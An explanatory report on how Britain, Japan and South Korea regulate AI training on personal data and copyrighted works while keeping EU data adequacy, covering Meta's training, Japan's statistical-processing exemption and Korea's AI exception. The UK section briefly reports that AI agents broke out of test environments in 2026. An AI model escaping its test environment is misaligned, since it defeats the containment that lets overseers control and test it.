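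The Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common European position that September and received it in December. Meta changed its notices and objection form in response to the Irish authority, and began training on the public posts of adults in the EU at the end of May 2025. Days earlier, a court in Cologne had refused a consumer organisation's request to stop the training. Like the ICO, the Irish authority let Meta rely on legitimate interests and a right to object, without requiring consent.

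The eight-month gap reflects how the regulators worked rather than a difference in law. In September 2024 the British rules on legal grounds and the right to object were still essentially the same as the EU's, and the government did not introduce its data bill until October. The ICO answered only for Britain and was content to monitor a company that had made some changes. The Irish authority had to expect objections from its counterparts in other member states, some of which took a stricter view, so it had good reason to get an agreed position first.

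When it assesses adequacy, the Commission can compare legal texts much more easily than it can judge how strictly a regulator enforces them. A country that wants to be more welcoming to developers can therefore get some way by enforcing the same rules more gently. The adequacy test also covers enforcement, so a pattern of leniency could become a problem at a review. But the Meta case would have been weak evidence against Britain in the 2025 renewal, because the EU's own regulators had by then let the company go ahead.

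### The copyright dispute

Training also involves copying, and much of the material developers copy is under copyright. British copyright law lets researchers copy works for data analysis without the owner's permission, but only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain on protected books or songs therefore generally needs a licence.

In December 2024 the government opened a consultation with four options. The government could leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception that rights holders could opt out of, with transparency rules. It preferred the last option. Most of the 11,520 responses reflected the views of rights holders, and most respondents rejected the government's preferred option. Creative businesses thought opting out would be impractical. Some AI companies and researchers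 also disliked the option because other countries allowed more.

The data bill was in Parliament at the same time, and peers tried to use it to protect creators. One peer moved an amendment to test whether the bill's broader definition of research would weaken copyright, according to the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Data Use and Access Bill HL* (2024). The definition applies only within the UK GDPR, so it does not change the copyright exception. The larger dispute was over amendments, first proposed by Baroness Kidron, to make developers more transparent about the works they used. The Commons rejected them, and the bill went back and forth between the Houses for about five weeks. Chris Bryant, the minister responsible for data protection, told the Commons that under the government's bill "not a single word of copyright law will have changed", according to Parallel Parliament's *Consideration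 of Lords message* (2025).

Adequacy entered the argument at this point, as the 2021 decisions were about to expire. A minister had told a UK Parliament committee that the Commission was "a little bit nervous" about assessing British law while a bill was still changing it, and the minister therefore wanted the bill passed soon. On 10 June, with the extension proposed but not yet adopted, Bryant again asked the Commons to reject the Lords' demands. *UK government rejects lawmakers' AI demands on data bill* (Hersey, 2025) reports that he raised concerns about adequacy in the debate. The approaching deadline had no bearing on what the law should say about copying, but it gave the government a reason to refuse further delay. It may have helped to end the dispute, though peers often give way when the elected House insists.

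Both Houses agreed the bill on 11 June. According to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025), the compromise left out the Kidron amendments and gave the government nine months to produce an economic impact assessment and a report.

The government published both on 18 March 2026, just inside the deadline. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it dropped the opt-out exception as its preferred option without choosing another. It said that it would not reform copyright until it was confident of the results, and that it had limited evidence on how copyright affects AI development in Britain. It proposed to gather more evidence, work with industry on voluntary transparency instead of requiring disclosure, and leave licensing to the market for now.

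The courts have not filled the gap. In the best-known British case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial, including the one about training. The High Court gave its judgment in November 2025, and DLA Piper (2026) expected any appeal to be many months away.

### Why the EU could not use adequacy over copyright

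If the government had gone ahead and let companies train on any published book, authors would have lost income, but the Commission would have had no ground to withdraw adequacy. Article 45 requires the Commission to assess the protection of personal data and the legal system that supports it. A novelist's right to be paid for copies of a novel is a property right, so a developer that copies the novel without a licence may owe the novelist money without having infringed anyone's data protection rights.

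Copyright and data protection law both cover some works. A photograph of a singer is the photographer's property and the singer's personal data, and the ICO has said that data protection law covers creative content whenever someone in it can be identified. Some creative businesses told the ICO that if scraping breaches copyright, it also breaches the data protection rule that any use of personal data must be lawful. If that is right, a copyright exception would remove one argument against scraping, but singers would keep all their rights under the GDPR. The Commission could object only if Parliament also exempted training from data protection law, which none of the government's four options involved.

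The EU would also have had a weak case on the merits, because its own copyright law has allowed commercial data mining since 2019 unless the owner opts out. British ministers abandoned an option close to this rule. British law now formally gives rights holders more protection than EU law does, which adequacy neither required nor prevented.

The government is also considering a new right against digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's face or voice. This right would be more relevant to the adequacy test, since faces and voices can be personal data, but it would add protection rather than reduce it.

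### The AI bill that has not appeared

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reported in October 2026 that the government had not introduced a bill to do this. The nearest equivalent was a set of powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, but ministers had not used them.

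Instead of a law, Britain has the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It was the world's first state body to specialise in the safety of advanced AI. Its staff test new models for dangerous capabilities before and after release, and companies give it access voluntarily.

Peers debated AI regulation in June 2026 at the prompting of Lord Holmes, a persistent advocate of an AI bill (Parallel Parliament, *AI Regulation Bill Debate*, 2026). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for a dedicated bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government made no commitment by the deadline for its reply, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

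In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on the most advanced models. It praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, that a company reports an accident, or that anyone acts when the institute and the company disagree about a risk. The committee listed ten gaps in the law, including no power to stop a deployment and no protection for whistleblowers.

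Ministers have acted in one area, cyber security, after AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. On 19 October they tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to find out how AI-related incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, sees it as a broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The two descriptions are compatible, because a power to investigate incidents can be very wide. The later rules will determine how wide this one is in practice.

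For everything else, the government has put an international agreement first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a dedicated British bill would come only after one. At the end of November the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute is to publish proposed standards for it. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting public services.

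### What ministers are worried about

No official document seems to give adequacy as a reason for or against an AI bill. When an MP asked in March 2025 whether the government had considered copying the EU AI Act, the minister Feryal Clark replied that Britain wanted a proportionate approach that supported growth and innovation, and that existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Parliament discusses adequacy in connection with data law. In December 2025, for instance, Lord Kirkhope asked how the government would keep the 2025 Act aligned with EU standards (Parallel Parliament, *Data Adequacy Status*, 2025).

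Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC in December 2026 that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. In terms of Bradford's Brussels effect, Reynolds doubts that the British market is big enough to keep them from withholding their models. His argument is strongest against a law that would make companies hand over models before release, and much weaker against a duty to report accidents, which costs a company little.

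According to press reports in early 2025, ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration, which opposed strict AI rules. Ministers also disagree among themselves. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to settle how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

Adequacy could still become relevant if an eventual bill followed the human rights committee, which also dealt with automated decisions and wanted a new AI regulator. The European Commission would have a reason to object if Parliament moved oversight of those decisions from the Information Commission to a body that took instructions from a minister.

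## Japan: separate rules for EU data, and a training exemption at home

Japan obtained adequacy in January 2019 by agreeing to protect data from the EU more strictly than its own residents' data. Its regulator wrote five extra rules for EU data, and the general privacy law did not change. In July 2026 parliament amended that law to let organisations share personal data, including medical records, for AI training without asking people's permission. The extra rules give Japan more room to do this than Britain has, because Britain has one law for everybody's data, but they cover only part of what the new exemption changes.

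### The five supplementary rules

Japan's general privacy law is the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). The European Commission made its adequacy finding conditional on extra safeguards for European data. Japan's data regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), set these out in its *Supplementary Rules under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2019). Japan recognised the EU's protection in return, according to Hunton's *European Commission Adopts Japan Adequacy Decision*.

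The PPC did not need a new statute, because the APPI already provided for stricter rules to bring Japanese protection into line with international standards. The supplementary rules bind every business that receives personal data from the EU on the basis of the adequacy decision, and people can sue over breaches. As the Japanese law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2018) understood it, a business that receives the data under standard contractual clauses does not have to apply the supplementary rules.

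The first rule requires businesses to handle European data on sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership with special care. The GDPR protects these categories, but the APPI omitted them from its list of information requiring such care, which includes race, creed, medical history, criminal records and some other matters. Another rule extended people's rights to see and correct their data to European data that a business would delete within six months, which the APPI's rights did not cover at the time.

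The rule limiting the purpose of use matters most for AI. A business that receives European data must find out and record the purpose for which the data left the EU, and may use it only for that purpose unless the person the data is about consents to another. If it gives the data to another Japanese business, that business must follow the same rule.

The business needs the person's informed consent for onward transfers of European data, unless Japan has recognised the destination's law as equivalent, the recipient is bound to an equivalent level of protection (for instance by contract), or one of a few narrow exceptions applies. Ordinary Japanese data may also go to a foreign company certified under an international framework, but European data may not go on that basis alone.

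The last rule concerns anonymised data, which the APPI regulates more lightly. A Japanese company that removes names from its records may keep the information needed to restore them if it stores that information securely. With European data, however, the company has to delete that information, because the data counts as anonymised only if nobody can reverse the process.

The PPC also has stronger enforcement powers over European data, at least on paper. Normally, it could order a company to comply only if the company had ignored a formal recommendation and a serious violation of someone's rights was imminent. In *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (BUSINESS LAWYERS, 2026), an interview on the 2026 reform, the legal scholar Katsuya Uga said the PPC had hardly issued any orders because this threshold was so high. Under the supplementary rules, ignoring a recommendation about European data without a good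 reason counts as an imminent serious violation in itself.

The European Commission held its first review meeting on the decision in October 2021. Earlier that year, Japan had changed its general data protection law. *個人情報保護法の改正について* (2021), an official outline of the reform, explains that the government did this partly to obtain an adequacy finding that would include academic research. The reform therefore replaced a blanket exemption for research with exceptions from particular duties. Extra rules for European data would probably not have been enough, because the PPC can tighten duties under the APPI, but most of those duties did not apply to researchers.

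### Why the government wanted a training exemption

The APPI requires consent at different points from the GDPR. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) explains that a company can generally collect and use personal data once it has stated its purpose, but needs consent to acquire sensitive data, share personal data with another organisation, send it abroad or change the purpose. Japan has no equivalent of the GDPR's legitimate interests ground for sharing data, so a developer that wants another company's records cannot argue that its interest outweighs people's rights.

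Web scraping was also risky, because public pages often mention somebody's illness or criminal record. In June 2023 the PPC warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data without consent, and to remove any it had collected anyway before building a training set. Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI)* lists this as one of two legal uncertainties behind the reform. The other was whether an AI provider that handles a client's data counts as the client's contractor, in which case it needs no consent.

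The pressure for change came from economic policy. In June 2025 the Cabinet called for an early bill as part of its plans for data use and growth, and in its national AI plan that December it told the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) to look at consent rules that would make AI development easier. The PPC set out the reform in January 2026 in *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針*, which refers to international trends in general terms but not to the EU or adequacy.

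The bill went to parliament on 7 April. The lower house passed it on 26 May and the upper house on 10 July, and the government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026. These dates come from *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, a detailed commentary on the Act by the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe (2026).

### What counts as statistical processing

Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues (2026) observe in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI* that the Act does not name generative AI. It uses a new concept, "statistical processing", which means analysing a large amount of information to produce information about its trends or characteristics. The result must not be information about individuals, and the PPC's rules must list the kind of activity as unlikely to harm people's rights.

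An organisation does not need consent to collect sensitive data that is already public for statistical processing, or to give personal data to somebody else who will use it only for that purpose. The permission to share includes sensitive data and data that is not public.

Japan's permission to collect is broader than EU law, which requires that the person meant to make the information public. In Japan, the information only has to be public when the developer collects it. Watanabe's examples of public data include illnesses reported in newspaper articles.

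The government confirmed that AI development can be statistical processing, but not every stage of it qualifies. In Watanabe's reading, what matters is whether the output "returns" to an individual:

| AI activity | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Training a general model on large amounts of data | It can |
| AI that estimates a person's health risk and shows it to them | Needs careful examination |
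| Scoring individual job applicants | In principle no |
| Inferring a person's politics, illnesses or creditworthiness | No, or high risk |

Fine-tuning a model on one person's preferences, or giving a chatbot someone's file to get answers about them, would also tend to fall outside the exemption, so it rarely applies to automated decisions about people. Japan has no general rule on profiling. The government told parliament that the existing ban on improper use and sector-specific laws were enough, but both houses asked the government to keep studying the question.

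Developers who use the exemption must meet certain conditions instead of obtaining consent. When data is shared, the two parties must publish their names and what they plan to do, and sign a written agreement that refers to the exemption. The recipient must keep the notice public for as long as it handles the data, stay within the published use, and in principle not pass the data on. *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft rules would put each deal on a single web page naming both parties.

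The conditions don't require a developer to weigh its interest against people's rights or offer a right to object. European developers who rely on legitimate interests must do both. But a European developer that has passed the balancing test doesn't have to sign this kind of agreement with its data supplier or publish a page about each deal. Tanaka and Wachi, in *Navigating Japan's proposed APPI amendments*, class the exemption as deregulation, while Watanabe sees it as an additional, heavily regulated route. It is both, since sharing that used to need consent no longer does if the conditions are met.

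### Fines and start dates

The PPC has never been able to fine companies directly. Under the Act it can do so for certain violations, including misuse of data obtained through the exemption, if all of these are true:

- the company received money or something else of value for the violation, or for stopping it;
- it did not take reasonable care to prevent the violation;
- more than 1,000 people are affected;
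- the harm to people's rights is significant.

The fine equals what the company gained, but is higher for repeat offenders and lower for companies that report themselves. GDPR fines can rise with a company's turnover, so they are a much greater threat to a large developer. Poor security cannot lead to a fine in Japan, although opposition members pointed out that it causes many leaks. It is unclear how the formula would apply to a developer that misuses hospital records to improve its own product, because nobody pays it for the misuse. The government called the scheme a "small start" and promised to revisit it in the three-yearly reviews of the law.

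Tougher criminal penalties start on 17 January 2027. The exemption and the fines start by mid-July 2028, on a date the Cabinet has yet to set. Orders and rules still have to settle much of the detail. In August 2026 the PPC prepared an overview of what they must cover, *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026), which is listed on the e-Gov Data Portal.

### Training a model on hospital records

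Suppose the exemption is in force and a Japanese company wants to train a model to recognise early pancreatic cancer from scans and doctors' notes. A private hospital in Osaka has 50,000 suitable records of Japanese patients.

Before the reform, the hospital would normally have needed the patients' consent to share their data. It could have hired the company as a contractor, but a contractor may only do the hospital's work, so the company could not have built a general product from the data. A separate law on medical data allows sharing through certified operators.

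Under the exemption, the hospital publishes the required notice and signs the agreement with the company, but it needs no consent. In parliament, the government accepted that hospitals could hand over named medical records in this way. It refused to require hospitals to remove names in every case because much medical data is unstructured text, which is laborious to clean. But the law allows sharing only where the recipient needs the data. Watanabe's *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (2026), an account of the debates, reports the government's view that sharing names is illegal if they are clearly unnecessary and easy to remove. The minister in charge gave follow-up scans of pancreatic cancer as an example of data for which names are unnecessary.

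The hospital's doctors still have a duty of secrecy. The health ministry said the exemption does not automatically excuse a breach, though following the exemption's conditions counts in the doctor's favour. The company also has to consider what its model will do. Training it to recognise how the disease usually looks probably qualifies, but a tool that then tells a patient her own risk is close to the case that Watanabe says needs careful examination.

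Opposition members objected that any company could now obtain records that the special medical law reserves for certified operators. Three opposition groups in the upper house proposed excluding sensitive data from the exemption, but the committee rejected the proposal two days before the Act passed.

Now suppose the Osaka hospital also has 5,000 records that a hospital in Lyon sent for a joint study of surgical outcomes, relying on the adequacy decision. The Lyon hospital still needed a legal ground and an exception for health data under the GDPR to share them, because adequacy only removes the need for extra transfer safeguards. In Osaka, the supplementary rules apply to the records.

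| Question | Osaka patients | Lyon patients |
|---|---|---|
| May the company train its cancer model on the records without consent? | Yes, with the notice and agreement | Probably not, because they came for a study of surgery |
| Is a note about sexual orientation sensitive data in itself? | No | Yes |
| May the hospital send the records to an American developer? | Yes, if the developer has a system that meets Japanese standards, which a certificate can show | Only with informed consent or a binding agreement on equivalent protection, apart from narrow exceptions |
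| Do the records count as anonymised if the hospital keeps the key? | Yes, if it keeps the key secure | No |

The first row includes "probably" because the PPC wrote the supplementary rules seven years before the exemption, so they do not specify which prevails. The exemption lets the hospital hand over the records without consent, while the supplementary rules limit the new holder to the original purpose. The supplementary rules are meant to be stricter than the Act, which suggests that the purpose rule prevails. If the Lyon hospital had originally sent the records to train this model, the purpose rule would not be an obstacle, and the remaining differences would concern transfers abroad, anonymisation and the wider definition of sensitive data.

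### Does the separation free Japan's AI policy?

In 2026 it seems to have largely done so. The main arguments in parliament were about patients, doctors and foreign companies. Each house attached a non-binding resolution asking the government to consider consistency with the GDPR, and the government cited the GDPR among its reasons for protecting children up to the age of 16. But the lower house mentioned the GDPR in the same sentence as its wish not to discourage AI development, and it also warned against reading "statistical processing" too narrowly. European developers can often train on personal data without consent, so consistency with the GDPR can also be an argument for loosening Japanese law. The upper house worded its resolution more cautiously and also asked for proper protection of people's rights.

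The separation is incomplete, however. The European Commission found the APPI adequate "as complemented by" the supplementary rules, which fill five gaps. The general law protects European data in every other respect. When parliament removes a consent requirement from that law, Europeans lose it too, unless one of the five rules prevents this. The purpose rule protects the Lyon records, but not data that a European company sends to Japan for broadly worded purposes such as "research and product development". A Japanese recipient could probably share that data for AI training without asking anyone.

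The European Commission could object to this at a review, because a safeguard it relied on in 2019 would be weaker. The PPC could easily remedy the problem by adding a sixth rule that excludes European data from the exemption. It could do so before the exemption starts and without a vote in parliament. South Korea, which also has supplementary rules and an AI exception, could consider the same remedy. The constraint remains, but separate rules make it much easier to satisfy, because the government can make a concession to the EU without changing its policy for the 120 million people who live in Japan.

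This remedy works only where the general law already applies. When Japan wanted adequacy for academic research in 2021, it had to change the law for Japanese researchers as well.

### Mixed training sets

Separate rules for EU data work only if the recipient knows which data came from the EU. This is simple bookkeeping while the hospital's records are still files, and the supplementary rules already require the recipient to record the purpose. The Osaka hospital can label the 5,000 Lyon records and keep them out of the company's training set.

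If it forgets, the mistake is hard to undo. All 55,000 records adjust the same parameters during training, so no part of the finished model comes only from the Lyon patients' records. The company could delete their files, but the government told parliament that no general technique can prove that a model has lost all the personal data it learned. The only certain remedy is to retrain the model without the Lyon records.

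Japanese and European authorities also differ on when a trained model counts as personal data. An expert witness told parliament that training a foundation model does not anonymise the data, because outsiders may still be able to reconstruct some of it or find out whose records the developer used. The government replied that the exemption requires developers to process the data until it no longer concerns individuals, which makes the risk extremely low. It added that a developer who had taken reasonable technical measures would not automatically be in breach if some link to a person remained. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the remaining risk is insignificant. If the cancer model retains traces of the Lyon patients' data, it could therefore count as a statistical product in Osaka and as personal data in Lyon.

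A developer with mixed data can leave out the European records, train a separate model on them, or apply the stricter rules to everything. The company in the example would probably leave them out, because they are less than a tenth of its data. A multinational with customer records from both places might find it easier to apply the European standard throughout, which would give its Japanese customers protection that their parliament had decided not to require.

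Developers of general language models will rarely face this choice. The supplementary rules do not apply to web pages that developers scrape themselves because, as in the United States, those pages are not transferred under the adequacy decision.

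## South Korea: an AI exception passed a month after a favourable review

South Korea's adequacy decision, like Japan's, is based on a general data law and supplementary rules. On 20 August 2026 its National Assembly voted to let organisations train AI on personal data collected for other purposes, without consent and without removing names or faces, if the data regulator approves the project first. Four weeks earlier, the European Commission had published a favourable review of Korean data protection that did not mention the bill. Organisations could probably use data from the EU under the exception, because Korea's supplementary rule is deliberately less restrictive than Japan's.

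### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2021 | The Commission adopts the adequacy decision |
| March 2023 | Korea amends its Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) and adds a right against automated decisions |
| January and March 2025 | Members of two rival parties introduce bills for an AI exception |
| 16 September 2025 | Korea's matching recognition of the EU takes effect |
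| 17 October 2025 | European and Korean officials hold the review meeting |
| 14 May 2026 | A National Assembly committee approves a merged AI bill |
| 23 July 2026 | The Commission publishes its favourable review |
| 20 August 2026 | The National Assembly passes the AI bill |
| 10 November 2026 | The EDPB adopts a statement on the review, which it announces the next day |
| First half of 2027 | The AI exception should take effect |

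Korea's right against automated decisions came fifteen months after the EU's adequacy decision, so Korea did not need it to obtain adequacy. The AI bills were already before the National Assembly when the review meeting took place, so the Commission had the chance to ask about them.

### Adequacy without a rule on automated decisions

In 2021 PIPA contained no general rule on decisions made by software alone. The European Commission acknowledged this when it granted adequacy in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/254* (2021), but thought the gap unlikely to affect Europeans. It reasoned, as it had for Japan, that the European exporter will typically make such decisions.

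The decision's scope made this easier to argue. It excludes personal credit information held by organisations that Korea's Financial Services Commission oversees, such as banks, insurers and credit rating agencies, so most loan refusals fell outside it. It did cover recruitment, and PIPA gave a European candidate no specific right to challenge a rejection by a Korean employer's software.

The EDPB did not oppose the 2021 decision. Its chair at the time, Andrea Jelinek, called core aspects of Korean law essentially equivalent to EU law and asked the Commission to clarify some points and monitor the country closely. *EDPB adopts opinion on draft South Korea Adequacy Decision*, a notice from EFDPO, a federation of data protection officers, quotes her remarks.

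Since the 2023 reform, people in Korea can refuse an automated decision, including one by an AI system, or ask for an explanation, if it significantly affects their rights or obligations. The EDPB welcomed this in November 2026 and considered Korean protection still essentially equivalent to the GDPR's. A Korean company can go ahead with an automated decision and leave the person to object afterwards, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR bans such decisions, with exceptions. The EDPB had already accepted a system like Korea's in Britain, so Korea is further evidence that European authorities do not insist on a ban. They still take the subject seriously at home, and at the same meeting the EDPB chose automated screening of job applicants as the theme of its joint enforcement work for 2027.

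### Did adequacy bring about the right?

The EU's influence on the 2023 reform is easiest to see in the rules on international transfers. The reform let Korea formally recognise other countries' data protection as equivalent to its own, much as the Commission does. In a joint statement, Ko and Reynders (2024), then the head of the Korean regulator and the EU's justice commissioner respectively, said this opened the way for a mutual arrangement. The EU became the first jurisdiction Korea recognised.

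No similar statement links adequacy to the right against automated decisions, and several facts suggest that adequacy was not the reason for it. The Commission had just found that Korea did not need such a right for adequacy. Korean officials could have addressed any remaining concern with another supplementary rule covering only European data, as they had on other subjects, but they created a right for everybody. Korea had also given people a right to an explanation of automated credit assessments in its credit information law in 2020, so the 2023 reform extended an idea already in Korean law.

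The adequacy talks may still have influenced the reform. The Korean government sent it to the National Assembly in September 2021, three months before the Commission adopted its decision, so officials were drafting it while they negotiated with Brussels. They may have wanted to make a good impression, or they may have regarded the GDPR as the model for a modern data law. Governments also copy the EU for reasons unrelated to data flows. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, attributes the initially EU-style design of Korea's AI Framework Act, which the adequacy test does not cover, partly to the institutional incentives of the agency that led it. The right therefore most likely arose from domestic demand and followed a European model, with adequacy adding little.

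Adequacy seems to have had more effect through the supplementary rules. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the review published in July, explains that PIPA's general text now contains some of these rules, so they protect Koreans as well. Korea will therefore revoke the separate versions.

| Supplementary rule for data from the EU | After the 2026 review |
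|---|---|
| Limits on using the data for a new purpose | Stays |
| Protection when the data goes on to another country | Revoked |
| Notice to the people concerned | Stays |
| Limits on a special exemption for pseudonymised data | Revoked |
| The regulator's power to order corrective measures | First part revoked |
| How PIPA applies to national security | Stays |

In these areas, Korea first made a concession for Europeans and later gave its own residents similar protection. In the European Commission's press release (2026), Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, said that the two frameworks were "closer than ever". Four weeks later, the vote in Seoul moved Korea's general law away from the EU's.

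### Why developers wanted the original data

Korean law is stricter than the GDPR on some points that matter to AI developers. A private company may reuse personal data if the new use is reasonably related to the original purpose. Otherwise it needs separate consent or a special legal provision, except in emergencies. A company can rely on legitimate interests only if its interest is "manifestly superior" to the person's, a harder test than the GDPR's. The European Commission's 2021 assessment also found Korea's grounds for using sensitive data more restrictive than the EU's.

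Companies could already use pseudonymised data, which no longer identifies anyone without additional information, for statistics and scientific research without consent. Developers complained that removing identifying details often ruins video, audio and images as training material. ZDNet Korea (2026), in its report on the vote, gives the example of self-driving cars. Their systems have to learn from people's posture and small movements, and from their position relative to vehicles and objects, as well as recognise faces and number plates.

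The government's regulatory sandbox, which exempts new products from certain rules under conditions, had temporarily allowed developers of tools against voice phishing and of self-driving robots to work with original recordings. South Korea's regulator has the same English name as Japan's, the Personal Information Protection Commission, but abbreviates it as PIPC. In *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), the PIPC pointed out that sandbox approvals last only two to four years. It also argued that exemptions in laws meant to promote industry had not protected privacy well enough, and that they belonged in the general data protection law. Its chair, Kyung Hee Song, presented the change as necessary at a time when AI development drives national competitiveness. The statement did not mention the EU.

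### What the exception allows

The most detailed account is BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), by a Korean law firm. The new Articles 28-12 to 28-15 let an organisation use personal data that it has lawfully collected to develop an AI system, or improve an existing one, beyond the purpose of collection. It has to meet three conditions:

1. Given the type of data and its relevance to the project, anonymised or pseudonymised data would make development difficult.
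2. The organisation has safeguards that meet standards in a Presidential Decree, for instance a secure environment for processing the data.
3. The project serves the public interest, protects the interests of the people concerned or of others, or promotes social benefit, and the risk of unfairly harming anyone's interests is manifestly low.

The PIPC's English press release puts "or" between the need for original data and the public interest, which suggests that either is enough. But the release is an unofficial translation, and BKL and another Korean law firm, Shin & Kim, both describe the conditions as cumulative.

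The exception covers reuse of data that an organisation already holds. BKL says that collecting new data, passing data to others and using it in regulated sectors such as finance would each need separate analysis. Japan's exemption, by contrast, mainly covers collecting public data and sharing data between organisations. A Korean company would therefore have trouble using the exception to obtain a hospital's records, though the hospital could itself apply to train a model on them.

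Every project needs a decision by the PIPC, which checks that the conditions are met and can add others. If the project involves sensitive data or identification numbers, or could seriously affect people, the organisation may first have to submit a risk assessment under criteria that the decree will set. The PIPC publishes the applicant's name, the main points of its decision and a summary of any assessment. The organisation must state in its privacy policy which types of data it is using and why. The PIPC can use a shorter procedure for a project that is substantially the same as one it has already examined.

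The PIPC also decides which ordinary duties to set aside. It can choose from these:

- the limits on using or sharing data beyond the original purpose (Articles 18 and 19);
- the duties to tell people where an organisation obtained their data and how it uses it (Articles 20 and 20-2);
- the restrictions on sensitive data and on identification numbers, including the resident registration number (Articles 23 to 24-2);
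- the restrictions on cameras (Articles 25 and 25-2);
- the rules on hiring contractors abroad to process data (Article 28-8).

A parliamentary committee clarified at a late stage that approval does not automatically lift all of these duties. The PIPC must name the ones a project may ignore.

The list does not include people's rights to see, correct and delete their data or to have its use suspended, or their right against automated decisions. A person who hears about a project can therefore ask the organisation to stop using their data. But PIPA lets an organisation refuse when a law specifically authorises the use, and a developer with the PIPC's approval would probably argue that the exception does so.

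After approval, the PIPC must supervise the project periodically. It must stop all the processing if the organisation obtained approval by improper means, no longer meets the conditions, has no realistic prospect of achieving its aim, or fails to start within six months without a good reason. If a model has already learned from the data, stopping the processing may come too late, as with the Lyon records in Osaka.

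### The objections

Korean civic groups campaigned against the bill until the week before the vote. Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage* that the groups wanted to stop companies from training on raw, identifiable data without consent. They had few allies in the National Assembly because both main parties had proposed versions of the exception.

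Kyoungsic Min makes another criticism in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, written for an association of privacy professionals. Min argues that the amendment moves the decision about using data from companies working within enforceable limits to the PIPC, and asks who will supervise the PIPC. Under the GDPR, a developer judges for itself whether it may use the data, and a regulator can punish it for judging wrongly. Under the Korean exception, the regulator that would punish the developer has already approved the project and chosen which rules to suspend.

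The PIPC also has an interest in the exception's success. In July, according to ZDNet Korea, it announced a support system to reduce legal uncertainty for AI developers and promoted the planned exception for original data. This matters because adequacy requires an independent regulator. Helping an industry does not put a regulator under a minister's orders, but it may make refusing an application harder.

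The PIPC's record offers some reassurance. In its July review, the European Commission credited it with fining Google and Meta for collecting data illegally and with investigating transfers abroad by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer. The PIPC has also examined new services before launch, including an AI assistant from the Korean internet company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea's PIPC says companies credit pre-launch reviews with cutting legal uncertainty* (2025) reports that it examined 15 services in two years, which is a manageable load. If hundreds of developers apply under the exception, the PIPC will have to rely more on the shorter procedure, and much will depend on how similar two projects must be for that procedure to apply.

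### Could a developer use data from the EU?

Japan's supplementary rule allows a new purpose only with the person's consent. Korean law treats receiving data from the EU as collecting it, and Korea's supplementary rule fixes the purpose of collection as the one for which the European exporter sent the data. But the rule leaves PIPA's general exceptions in place, including the one for special legal provisions. The European Commission accepted this in 2021 because a change of purpose must not unfairly harm the person's interests, and because any law that authorises one must meet the Korean constitution's requirements of necessity and proportionality.

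Suppose the German subsidiary of a Korean carmaker sends camera footage to headquarters in Seoul so that engineers can investigate faulty brakes. The footage shows pedestrians' faces. Headquarters later wants to use the footage to train a delivery robot to avoid people.

Under the supplementary rule, the footage counts as collected to investigate the brakes. Training a robot is not reasonably related to that purpose, so headquarters needs consent or the exception. It can tell the PIPC that blurring faces hides where people are looking, that it will keep the footage in a secure environment, and that safer robots benefit society. If the PIPC agrees, it can set aside the limit on new purposes. The conditions and the list of duties are the same for footage from Germany as for footage from Seoul.

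The notice rule would do little to help the pedestrians. The Korean recipient must inform people in the EU within a month of receiving their data, unless it has no contact details for them. The pedestrians would have to find out about the project from the carmaker's privacy policy or the PIPC's website.

The argument that the supplementary rule should prevail because it exists to give Europeans extra protection is weaker in South Korea than in Japan. The Korean rule sets out how PIPA's articles on purpose limitation apply to European data, so it would have little effect if the PIPC suspended those articles for a project. The PIPC also issued the rule as a notification, which would not normally override a later act of the National Assembly. Until the PIPC or a court decides otherwise, the better reading is that a developer can use European data if it obtains approval.

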